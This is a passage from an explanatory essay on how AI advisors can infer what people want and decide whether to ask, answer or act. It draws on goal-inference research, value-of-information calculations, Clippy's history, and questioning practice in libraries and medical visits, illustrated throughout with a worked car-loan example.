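A stricter setting would have produced fewer false alarms. In simulations, SENSEI could raise the share of correct reports above 80%, but it then found only about 60% of the gaps. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each error does. In a cooking game, an unnecessary tip wastes a few seconds, but an advisor who keeps explaining things people already know may lose their trust.

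Hiranaka and colleagues also warn that their system treats the expert's way as the right one, so it could count a valid alternative as an error. C's plan may be such an alternative.

### The identification problem

The first message fits both explanations, A and B. This is an example of the identification problem, in which different combinations of goals and beliefs can predict the same behaviour. More evidence separated A from B here, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to single out one explanation without further assumptions.

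They divide a person into two parts. One is what the person wants. The other is a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Suppose an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. For any set of wants at all, there is some planner that would turn those wants into that behaviour. Someone who always repays loans early might:

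- want to pay less interest, and be good at getting what they want;
- want to pay as much interest as possible, and always choose the worst way to do it;
- want nothing, and repay early regardless;
- want to perform precisely the actions they perform, for their own sake.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the strange explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and by this measure the strange ones are very simple. The last two need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The second is the first with both parts reversed, which adds almost nothing to the program. A realistic account of a person would have to include all their actual biases, so it is probably longer than the strange ones, although the researchers argue this but do not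 prove it.

The problem also arises with ordinary motives. In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, a very strong hand. Bob is betting confidently, but he can beat her only if he has two particular cards. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Her call is consistent with either of these opposite goals, each paired with a different belief about Bob's cards.

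In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a helper who has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of experiences. The helper's task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because nobody will ever have so much data, and he considers it unsolved.

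Predicting people and helping them require different things. A perfect model of B predicts that B will repay the €6,000, and an assistant that copied B would repay it too. To do better than B, the assistant has to know that the repayment is a mistake and that the wish for a lower instalment is not. More data about B's behaviour makes the prediction more accurate but does not show which behaviour is a mistake. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

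He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. Much of the car-loan case is narrow, because the contract settles whether the instalment will fall, but other parts are not. Some people would use their last savings to clear a debt because they hate owing money. An advisor could regard this as a preference to respect or as a failure to think about emergencies, and the payment would be consistent with both.

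### Ways around the problem

Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Advisors may still be able to infer goals, but the proof shows that their inferences depend partly on assumptions that the person's behaviour cannot confirm.

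One reply is to state such an assumption and build it into the model. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan only a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. A program built on this assumption can infer what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. But each assumption covers one kind of error. A model of short-sighted planning would not identify B's problem, because B could think many months ahead and still be wrong about the contract.

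Another reply is to collect more varied evidence. Alice's motives would become clearer if she played a hand in which she could see Bob's cards. This still assumes that she wants the same thing in both hands, but few people would dispute that. Emotional reactions help too. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied whether a person had wanted, expected or caused an outcome, and found that observers could work out what the person wanted from their reaction in every case. B would be dismayed to see another instalment of €365 after repaying the €6,000, while A would not be surprised. But the money would be gone by then, so an advisor needs earlier evidence.

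Speech often provides the evidence needed to choose between rival explanations. One sentence about a pay cut would do more to separate explanation A from explanation B than months of bank records. But an advisor still has to make assumptions, because people can be wrong about their own motives. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Christiano imagines a table that includes everything a person would ever say, and he considers the problem unsolved even with that table. Still, an advisor with a limited question can fairly safely assume that people usually mean what they say about their own plans.

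### Combining actions with instructions

What people say is often ambiguous until you see what they are doing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that uses both a person's words and their actions. In the main test, a person and a robot move around a grid containing four coloured gems, some behind locked doors. The person wants one of the gems and says something like "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys.

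For each gem, CLIPS works out how the person and the robot could sensibly reach it together. It then asks two questions about each of these joint plans:

1. How likely are the person's movements so far, if they are following this plan? The roughly rational actor supplies the answer.
2. How likely are the person's words? CLIPS assumes that people mention a few important steps of their plan and leave out the rest. A language model estimates how likely someone is to express those steps in the words the person used.

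CLIPS multiplies the two answers by the prior to get a posterior for each gem. Because it reasons about whole plans, it can also fill in what the person left out. When someone asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, the robot fetches both.

CLIPS does not count the robot's own behaviour as evidence about the person. If it did, a robot that had not yet moved might conclude that the person had chosen a goal they needed no help with.

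The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only actions, and with 100 people who judged the same kinds of scene. The table shows the average probability, over 30 problems, that each gave to the gem the person in the scene really wanted.

| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 |
| Words only | 0.55 |
| Actions only | 0.31 |
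| Actions and words (human judges) | 0.67 |

Guessing among four gems would give 0.25, so the actions alone were almost uninformative. They helped a great deal when combined with words, because they showed which of several possible meanings the person intended. No method could have scored 1, since some scenes were ambiguous by design. In a second test, with household tasks such as laying a table, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, against 0.37 with words only and 0.25 with actions only.

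An advisor could combine evidence about the car loan in the same way. The request to repay €6,000 fits several goals, as would a record that the person had recently looked up how to defer a payment, but together they would point strongly to B.

CLIPS could not advise B, though. It chooses from a list of goals that its designers supply, and it assumes that the person understands how the world works, so it cannot represent a false belief like the one about the instalment. It also cannot ask the person what they mean, an ability that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left for later work.

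### Letting a language model propose the explanations

Nobody can list every goal and belief that people might have, so recent systems use a language model to generate possible explanations in plain words and then compare them.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe a system that answers questions about what people in a story or scene think or want. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to understand other people's mental states.) It works roughly as follows:

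1. A language model extracts the relevant facts, such as what the person did and said.
2. It suggests a few possible values for each mental state that might matter, such as the person's goal or what they believe.
3. The system discards suggestions that are clearly implausible.
4. The language model estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, for example how likely the action is given a certain goal and belief. The system combines them into posteriors.
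5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another mental state to the model or looks further back in time, and tries again.

In the last step, the system weighs certainty against effort. It scores each version of its model by how low the entropy of the answer is, minus a penalty for each mental state the model includes. For the car loan, it might start with only the person's goal, find that several goals fit, and then add what the person believes about the contract. Unlike CLIPS, it can represent a false belief that a designer didn't specify in advance.

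*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a conversation in which the goals change. In its example, a shopping assistant begins with the goal "buy cake ingredients". After some discussion, the goal becomes "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and the person adds "don't buy dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, removes those that no longer fit and ranks the rest.

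In one version, the language model compares the sets two at a time and picks the one that is more likely given the conversation. The assistant acts only on sets that win often and have a consistent enough record of wins and losses. Human judges and a language model both rated this method above an assistant that simply read the whole conversation before each action. However, the shoppers were simulated, each with a detailed preference profile, and real people may have less settled preferences or describe them less well. The method also tracks goals but not beliefs, so it might record that B wants a lower instalment without detecting that the repayment will not produce one.

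All these methods fail if nobody proposes the true explanation. Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses on the list, and a missing hypothesis stays at zero whatever the person says. Suppose the person with the car loan is getting divorced and wants the car out of joint names, but the advisor has thought only of A, B and C. The person asks, "Does my ex have to sign anything?" None of the three hypotheses explains the question, so the advisor gives it a likelihood of 0.01 under each. Because the likelihoods are equal, the posteriors do not change, and B remains the most probable at 0.6.

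The calculation does contain a warning that is easy to miss. Before the final division, the products add up to only 0.01, compared with 0.20 for the question about the lower payment. A very low total means that the person did something unlikely under every hypothesis the advisor considered. This is a good reason to look for a missing explanation, though not proof of one, since the exact wording of any long or unusual message is improbable. If the advisor had given divorce a probability of 0.02, and the question about the ex a likelihood of 0.5 under that hypothesis, the posterior probability of divorce would have jumped to about 0.5.

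AutoToM's stopping rule offers little protection here, because its score rewards certainty and a system can be certain about the best of several wrong explanations. Ma and colleagues' method offers more protection. It looks for new goals after every exchange, so an explanation that was missing at first can be added later. Also, when it compares two sets of goals, the language model may judge both unlikely, in which case both lose. A list of only bad explanations can therefore score badly as a whole, which cannot happen when the probabilities have to add up to 1.

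A language model is most likely to suggest common explanations, so it will tend to miss the right one when a person's situation is unusual. An advisor can reserve some probability for "something else", but cannot easily estimate how likely a given message would be under a hypothesis that specifies no goals or beliefs. The person knows the missing explanation and may supply it if the advisor allows answers that are not on the list.

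## Deciding whether to ask, answer or act

After the person asks when the lower payment starts, the advisor assigns a probability of 0.6 to B, 0.3 to A and 0.1 to C. B is the best guess, but it has a 0.4 probability of being wrong. The advisor can ask what the person wants, give the advice that suits B, or, if it has access to the person's accounts, act for them.

### What an answer is worth

To choose between these, the advisor has to estimate how good each piece of advice would be for A, B and C. In the invented scores below, 10 is the best result for each person, and −10 is the result if B spends their savings on a repayment that leaves the instalment at €365.

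| Advice | A: save interest | B: lower the instalment | C: get a mortgage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to repay | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Keep the savings and renegotiate the loan | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Save for a deposit | 0 | 2 | 10 |

After the first message, A had a probability of 0.6, and B and C had 0.2 each. On average, explaining the repayment was then worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4

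Explaining was the best advice available without asking, worth 4.4 compared with 4.0 for renegotiating and 2.4 for saving for a deposit. If the advisor had asked a question that revealed who the person was, it could have given advice worth 10 in every case, a gain of 5.6.

The value of information from a question is the expected worth of the best advice once the answer is known, minus the expected worth of the best advice now. To calculate the first amount, the advisor finds the best advice for each possible answer and averages the expected worth of that advice, weighted by how likely each answer is.

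After the person's remark about a lower payment, renegotiating is the best advice and is worth 7.0, so a fully revealing answer would add only 3.0. The advisor should ask if the answer would add more than the question takes away in time and irritation. If being asked takes away 4 points, the advisor should have asked after the first message but should give the advice without asking after the remark.

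### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

Another way to judge a question is by its expected information gain, which is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. A fully revealing answer removes all the uncertainty, so it gains 1.37 bits after the first message and 1.30 bits after the remark. The information gain is almost unchanged, but the value of asking has nearly halved because the remark changed the advisor's default advice. The old advice was disastrous for B, while the new advice suits B and does A and C little harm.

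A rule based on confidence misses the change too, because the leading hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 both times.

The two measures also rank questions differently. The table compares questions that settle only whether the person is A, is B or is C.

| What the answer settles | Gain after first message | Value after first message | Gain after remark | Value after remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
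| Whether the person is A | 0.97 bits | 4.4 | 0.88 bits | 2.4 |
| Whether the person is B | 0.72 bits | 4.0 | 0.97 bits | 2.2 |
| Whether the person is C | 0.72 bits | 1.6 | 0.47 bits | 0.6 |

After the first message, asking about B and asking about C are equally informative, but asking about B is two and a half times as valuable because it prevents the worst mistake. After the remark, asking about B is the most informative, but asking about A is slightly more valuable. If the person turns out not to be A, the advisor can recommend keeping the savings, which is good for B and tolerable for C.

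Some informative questions have no value. Suppose the advisor is sure that the person is A, but doesn't know whether they will spend the saved interest on a holiday or put it in a pension. If the two are equally likely, the answer gives the advisor one bit of information but doesn't change the advice.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Researchers at Microsoft began applying this kind of reasoning to office software in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which experts in another room watched people use the spreadsheet program Excel and typed advice to them. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Bad advice was harmful because people took it seriously and started trying out the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed right and gave more of the same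 advice. With practice, they offered less advice and worded it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

The team's prototype for Excel estimated which of about 40 problems a user had, based on signs such as searching through menus, pausing or undoing a step. It separately estimated the probability that the user would welcome help. If that probability passed a threshold, which users could set with a slider, a small window appeared. The window closed with an apology if the user ignored it.

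Microsoft shipped a version of this work in 1997 as the Office Assistant, best known for its paperclip character, Clippy. The product relied only on a user's most recent actions and did not account for the user's skill. It also left out the part that estimated whether help was welcome, so the probabilistic model ran only when a user asked for help. The Office team used simple rules to decide when Clippy should interrupt. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recalls worrying that this approach would distract people.

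According to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, experienced users found Clippy condescending, and new users tired of its repeated suggestions. Chris Pratley, a Microsoft engineer, said the company had optimised it for first-time use. Microsoft stopped switching it on by default in April 2001 (Tom's Hardware, *Clippy, Microsoft's hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today*, 2026). The product didn't use the Lumière team's method for deciding when to interrupt, so Clippy's failure isn't evidence against that method, and nobody knows whether the method would have prevented the failure.

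Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out how a program could choose between doing nothing, asking and acting. Suppose the right choice between helping and staying quiet scores 1 and the wrong choice 0, while asking first scores 0.8 whether or not the user wants help. The program should stay quiet if the probability that the user wants help is below 20%, act if it is above 80%, and ask in between. If the user is busy, so that an unwanted question scores only 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to between 38% and 71%. (These scores are invented.)

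Horvitz's example was Lookout, a program that read incoming emails and offered to schedule the meetings they mentioned. Two thresholds were enough because Lookout considered only one goal. An advisor with three hypotheses and three kinds of advice needs the fuller calculation.

### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an assistant who share a reward, although only the person knows what earns it. They take turns to act or speak. Asking a question is one of the assistant's possible moves and, like any other, is worth making only if it increases the shared reward. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

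Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had already studied a similar problem, in which an assistant watches someone whose goal is hidden and chooses when to help. They proved that finding the best strategy is intractable in general. In a restricted version, however, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal, with an expected shortfall no greater than the entropy of the distribution over goals. Uncertainty limits how much the person can lose in that version only because unhelpful actions are assumed never to hurt them, an assumption that B's −10 breaks.

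### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply assistance games to language models with a method called REVOIR. In their main test, it works as follows on each turn:

1. **Update the hypotheses.** A language model reads the conversation and proposes five things the person might mean. It scores how well each fits the conversation, and REVOIR scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities.
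2. **Estimate the value of answering now.** The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each hypothesis. REVOIR averages the ratings, giving likelier hypotheses more weight, and subtracts the cost of reading the answer.
3. **Estimate the value of asking.** The model drafts five questions. For each question, it simulates the reply that a person would give under each hypothesis, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it. REVOIR averages these ratings and subtracts the cost to the person of reading the question and writing the reply.
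4. **Compare.** REVOIR asks the best question if that has the higher value, and otherwise answers.

The person sets the penalty for long messages by saying how many words they are willing to read and write in each message. The penalty is zero up to that limit and then rises steadily, so that at twice the limit it equals the value of a perfect answer.

Expected information gain is a special case of REVOIR. If the only reward is confidence in the right hypothesis, REVOIR chooses the questions that reduce uncertainty most. The researchers used this version as a baseline in their tests.

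REVOIR plans only one step ahead, on the assumption that it will answer right after the person's reply. It can therefore undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second question.

### When a correction can replace a question

REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the person corrects a wrong answer. Suppose that correcting the advisor about the car loan takes as much effort as answering a question, and that everyone who receives wrong advice says so at once. If the advisor asks first, the person always has to make this effort. If the advisor gives its best guess after the first message, only B and C have to, which happens 40% of the time. The person gets the right advice either way, so asking first wastes effort.

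This depends on the person noticing the mistake. If C always notices but B notices only half the time, and otherwise makes the repayment, asking first is better whenever the penalty for a question is less than about 2.9 points. REVOIR would not detect this difference, because in the tests it gave every hypothetical person the same probability of objecting. But someone with a false belief, like B, may be the least likely to object.

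### How well REVOIR worked

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One question they discuss, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*?", has several answers because there are several versions of the film. One language model played the user, who had one meaning in mind, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, first when its answer was final and then when the user could correct it. ReAct is a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning in writing and acting, without explicitly calculating the value of asking a question.

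| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions + corrections, answer correctable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR using information gain | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.56 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

The differences in score are small, and ReAct did about as well as REVOIR. When users could correct it, REVOIR asked less than half as many questions as when they couldn't, and the total number of questions and corrections fell at every word limit except the tightest. That total rose for all the other methods that asked questions.

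With GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct when the answer was final. The information-gain and uncertainty-threshold rules came close to REVOIR's score but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The researchers also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each step when it used ReAct. With more reasoning, the model asked fewer questions, and above the "low" setting it hardly asked any. Its answers improved only a little, and not consistently. The researchers think models spend the extra reasoning on composing a better answer rather than on considering whether they have understood the question. Other small models showed a similar pattern.

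In a second test, called ADAPT, an assistant prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also outscored an assistant that always asked by about 6 percentage points.

Part of that success came from REVOIR's examples of other users' preferences. Without them it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as always asking, but with an eleventh of the questions. The 59% figure is for users who were among the examples, so 56% is a better guide to how REVOIR would do with someone new. The researchers also set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, so ADAPT is a poor test of how REVOIR behaves when questions are a real burden.

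Both tests used only simulated users. As a check, nine people read some of the CondAmbigQA conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, people would have accepted 10, so real users might make fewer corrections than the simulated ones did.

### Simpler rules

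Many systems avoid these calculations by asking until they are confident enough. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared that approach with a value-of-information rule in a game where the model had to guess either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's disease, for 10. The researchers tried nine settings for the simpler rules and, for each penalty for asking, compared the best setting with the value-of-information rule, which needed no tuning.

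| Cost of a question | Value-of-information rule | Best simpler rule | What that rule was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Ask until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Ask five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Ask until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Ask nothing |

The best simpler rule changed with the penalty for asking, so a designer would have to retune it for each new situation. But the value-of-information rule lost at the two highest penalties, and at the highest it did worse than never asking. With accurate estimates, it should do at least as well as never asking on average, since it always allows asking nothing. The model's estimates of its own uncertainty were probably wrong. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the diseases carried most of the points.

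Information gain can still help teach a model to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions whose answers made the user's true goal more predictable. They added it to five AI agents that handled customer-service requests for shops and airlines. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate.

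In a separate test, the researchers raised the number of questions the trained model could ask. Its success rate rose from about 15% to more than 21%, then levelled off or fell. In theory, an extra answer can't make a decision worse on average, because the advisor can ignore it. But language models are not as good at ignoring information, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra conversation distracted the model.

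Asking also helps little if the agent cannot use the answer. Giving one of the weaker agents the user's full instructions at the start raised its success rate only from 15.4% to 18%. Most of its failures had a cause other than not knowing what the user wanted.

Another simple rule is to limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested limits of one, two and three on eight models doing customer-service tasks for simulated users. They measured the burden on the user by counting each question as 1 unit and adding up to 2 more if it was hard to read or not worth asking. Compared with no limit:

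- one question cut the burden by 73% and kept 49% of what asking had added to task success;
- two questions cut it by 52% and kept 71%;
- three questions cut it by 36% and kept 80%.

The paper's headline figure is that the limits kept 86–94% of task success, but much of that success required no questions at all.

The limits worked better than telling models to ask sparingly, which cut the burden by only 16%. They also worked better than a rule that let a model ask only if the expected information gain was high enough. That rule left the burden slightly higher than having no rule. (Zhang and colleagues call it a "VoI gate", but it does not estimate how much the answer would improve the result.)

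The best limit on questions depended on the model. When the researchers counted each unit of burden as a loss of 3 points of task success, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. On phone-company tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 percentage points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. So a model that asks few questions has not necessarily failed to consider the user.

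A limit on the number of questions is crude, since it does not prevent pointless questions and can block a vital one once the limit is reached. However, it has the advantage of not depending on a model's estimates of its own uncertainty.

### Answering without asking

An advisor who is unsure can often give a useful answer without asking first. One way is to state the assumption behind the advice, as the experts in the Lumière study learned to do. This makes it easier for the person to correct a wrong guess.

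Another option is to cover two cases in one reply. For the car loan, the advisor could write: "Repaying €6,000 saves about €865 in interest, but your instalment stays at €365. If you need a lower payment, keep the money and ask the lender for a longer term." Suppose this reply is worth 9 points to A, 8 to B and 3 to C. After the first message, its expected worth is 7.6, compared with 4.4 for explaining the repayment alone. Asking a question and getting a fully revealing answer would then add only 2.4 points instead of 5.6. If asking subtracts 4 points, the advisor should no longer ask.

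This approach did surprisingly well in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly, with more than minimal reasoning, it scored higher than every method that asked questions, including REVOIR. Asked about *Miracle on 34th St*, it listed the actors from several versions. The scoring did not penalise long answers, so the result probably overstates how much people would like them. The film question also suits a list, because the user knows which version they meant and can find the right line at once.

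An answer that covers two cases works less well if people cannot tell which case is theirs. B might skip a paragraph headed "If you have misunderstood your loan". The version above avoids this by stating what will happen to the instalment, since B cares about that. It still does little for C, and adding a third and fourth case would soon make the answer longer than the clarifying question it replaced.

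An assistant that carries out tasks can also do only the part it is sure about. When Lookout could not determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an assistant could fill in the loan repayment form without sending it.

### Stakes, reversibility and patience

The value of asking rises in proportion to the stakes. If the person had €600 to spare instead of €6,000, and every score in the table were a tenth as large, a full answer after the first message would add 0.56 points instead of 5.6, but the information gain would still be 1.37 bits. In Dong and colleagues' guessing game, the value-of-information rule led to further questions about diseases even when they were only moderately informative, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess of an animal.

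Whether a mistake can be corrected in time depends on how easily its effects can be reversed. B can still reject an explanation after reading it, but may be unable to get back €6,000 that an assistant has already transferred.

Asking questions can use up a person's patience, and the number of questions is not the only factor. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read pairs of conversations and say which would be more tiring for the user. When both contained the same number of questions, the annotators usually chose the one whose questions were less worth asking, for example because the user had already given the answer or the agent could have looked it up. The length of the questions made little difference. The annotators were judging transcripts, not answering the questions themselves, but the finding suggests that an advisor should cut questions like these first, such as asking what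 the loan contract says when the advisor already has it.

An impatient person may reasonably prefer a quick explanation that covers two cases to being asked a question, but a transfer cannot cover both because the money either leaves the account or stays there. If an assistant had only the first message and was about to make a repayment it could not reverse, skipping the question would make sense only if the burden of being asked exceeded 5.6 points, over half the value of the right decision.

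## Asking questions that can show a guess to be wrong

Suppose an advisor decides to ask about the car loan when the person has sent only the first message, so A has a probability of 0.6, and B and C have 0.2 each. The advisor could ask "So you want to save on interest?" or "What do you hope will change once you have repaid it?" The second is a much better test, because the person could honestly say yes to the first even if B or C were true.

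### What makes a question a test

A question tests a hypothesis if its rivals predict different answers. The table gives invented probabilities for each answer.

| Answer | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"So you want to save on interest?"** | | | |
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **"What do you hope will change once you have repaid it?"** | | | |
| I'll pay less interest | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
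| My monthly payment will be lower | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| I'll find it easier to get a mortgage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Something vague ("I just want it gone") | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The person will probably say yes to the first question, which raises the probability of A only from 0.6 to 0.64. The advisor then explains how to repay, as they would have without asking. If the person answers the second question by mentioning the monthly payment, the probability of B rises from 0.2 to 0.78 and the advice changes. Using the scores from the previous section, the first question adds about 0.6 points to the expected value of the advice and the second adds about 3.4, compared with 5.6 for a fully revealing answer.

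The second question is open, but a closed question can work nearly as well. Suppose the advisor asks "Do you expect your monthly payment to go down?" and the probability of a yes is 0.9 for B, 0.1 for A and 0.2 for C. This question adds 3.2 points, but it covers only one possibility. Someone repaying because of a divorce would say no, and the advisor would become more confident in A. If asked the open question, that person could mention the divorce.

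An advisor can check a question in advance by writing down the answer each hypothesis predicts. If the answers are all the same, the question is not worth asking.

### Why people ask for confirmation

People often ask questions that they expect to confirm their guess. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two. They tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard each time that the set fitted, and announced the wrong rule. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

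Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha's *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) disputed the common view among psychologists that this result shows people looking for confirmation when they should look for counterexamples. Klayman and Ha said people use a "positive test strategy", checking cases where their guess predicts a yes. Such a test can still prove the guess wrong. If the real rule had been "even numbers going up by two", someone who tried 3, 5, 7 would have learned that their guess was too broad. The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because the guess is narrower than the real rule, so every set that fits the guess also fits the rule. Klayman and Ha argued that positive tests are often the better choice when what people are looking for is rare.

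Their argument applies to the car loan. "Do you expect your monthly payment to go down?" is a positive test of B, and it works because few people other than B would say yes. "So you want to save on interest?" is a positive test of A, but it fails because B and C would say yes too. So the advisor can look for a yes, as long as a yes would be unlikely if the guess were wrong.

In a conversation, unlike in a number puzzle, a question can change how the other person behaves. In 1978 Mark Snyder and William Swann asked people to find out whether a stranger was an extravert by choosing questions from a list. Participants tended to choose questions such as "What would you do to liven up a party?", which even a shy person can answer. The strangers then came across as more extraverted than they otherwise would have. Critics replied that most questions on the list took one personality or the other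 for granted. In experiments by Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok, people who could choose more informative questions generally preferred them. People may therefore be better at recognising a good test than at thinking of one, which is a reason to draft several questions and compare them.

### What librarians learned about the first question

Librarians have long known that a reader's first question may be a poor guide to what the reader needs. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four stages in how a question forms:

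1. The person has a need that they may not be able to put into words.
2. They form a vague description of it in their mind.
3. They turn this into a clear statement.
4. They recast the statement to suit what they think the library can provide.

Taylor called the last version the "compromised" need. The librarian hears only this version and has to work back towards the earlier ones. Similarly, B starts out worried about living on less money, but asks about repayment because that seems to be something a loan advisor can answer.

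In *Neutral Questioning* (1986), Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney advised librarians to ask about the situation a person is in, what they are missing, and how they hope to use the help. Typical questions are "What are you trying to do?" and "How would you like this to help you?" These are narrower than open questions in general. "Tell me about your car loan" is open, but B could answer it by listing the balance, the rate and the term. "What made you think about repaying it now?" is more likely to bring out the pay cut, and a similar question would work just as well for a mortgage or a divorce.

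Such questions don't favour a particular solution, but they still steer the conversation towards the person's circumstances. Some people will find that intrusive, and a bare "Why?" can sound like a demand for justification. An advisor can make the question easier to accept by explaining the reason for it, for example that the best use of the €6,000 depends on what the person needs it for.

### What happens in medical visits

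Researchers have tested the wording and timing of questions more directly in medicine. Patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but a typical opening question such as "What can I do for you today?" often brings out only one.

Many doctors do not ask even that. Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues, in *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, analysed recordings of 112 visits in the United States. In just 40 of these visits (36%), the clinician gave the patient an opening to explain why they had come. In 27 of those 40, the clinician interrupted the explanation, after a median of 11 seconds. Most often, the interruption was a closed question. The recordings came from trials of tools for choosing treatments, often for a condition the doctor already knew about, which may be one reason so few clinicians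 asked.

The 11-second figure is open to dispute because patients who were allowed to finish took a median of only 6 seconds. In *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, a letter to the journal, Mohammed and Yeung (2019) argued that at least half of the interrupted patients should therefore already have stated their concern. But the two figures describe different patients, and people with more to say are easier to interrupt. Singh Ospina and colleagues counted an interruption only if it left the patient's statement incomplete, and many of the patients who finished quickly had simply said they had no concerns.

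Interruptions are not always harmful. *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice*, by Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues, classed 83% of the 2,405 interruptions in 84 Dutch consultations as cooperative, such as requests for clarification. Patients interrupted slightly more often than doctors did. When the doctor interrupted first, it was after 36 seconds on average. These results partly conflict with those of Singh Ospina and colleagues because the two teams counted different things. If a doctor breaks in to ask how long a dizzy spell lasts, Plug and colleagues would call this cooperative because it stays on the patient's topic. Singh Ospina and colleagues would count it as an interruption if the patient never returned to the rest of the story.

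Even in writing, an advisor can cut a person's story short by asking a narrow question too early, such as "So you want to save on interest?" Doctors do this when they open with a guess like "Sore throat, huh?" Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, reviewed 177 studies that closely analysed recorded consultations. In one American study, patients who heard a general opening described their problems at greater length than those who heard a guess, and rated the doctor's communication more highly. But doctors may open with a guess mainly when the complaint is simple, which would explain some of the difference in length.

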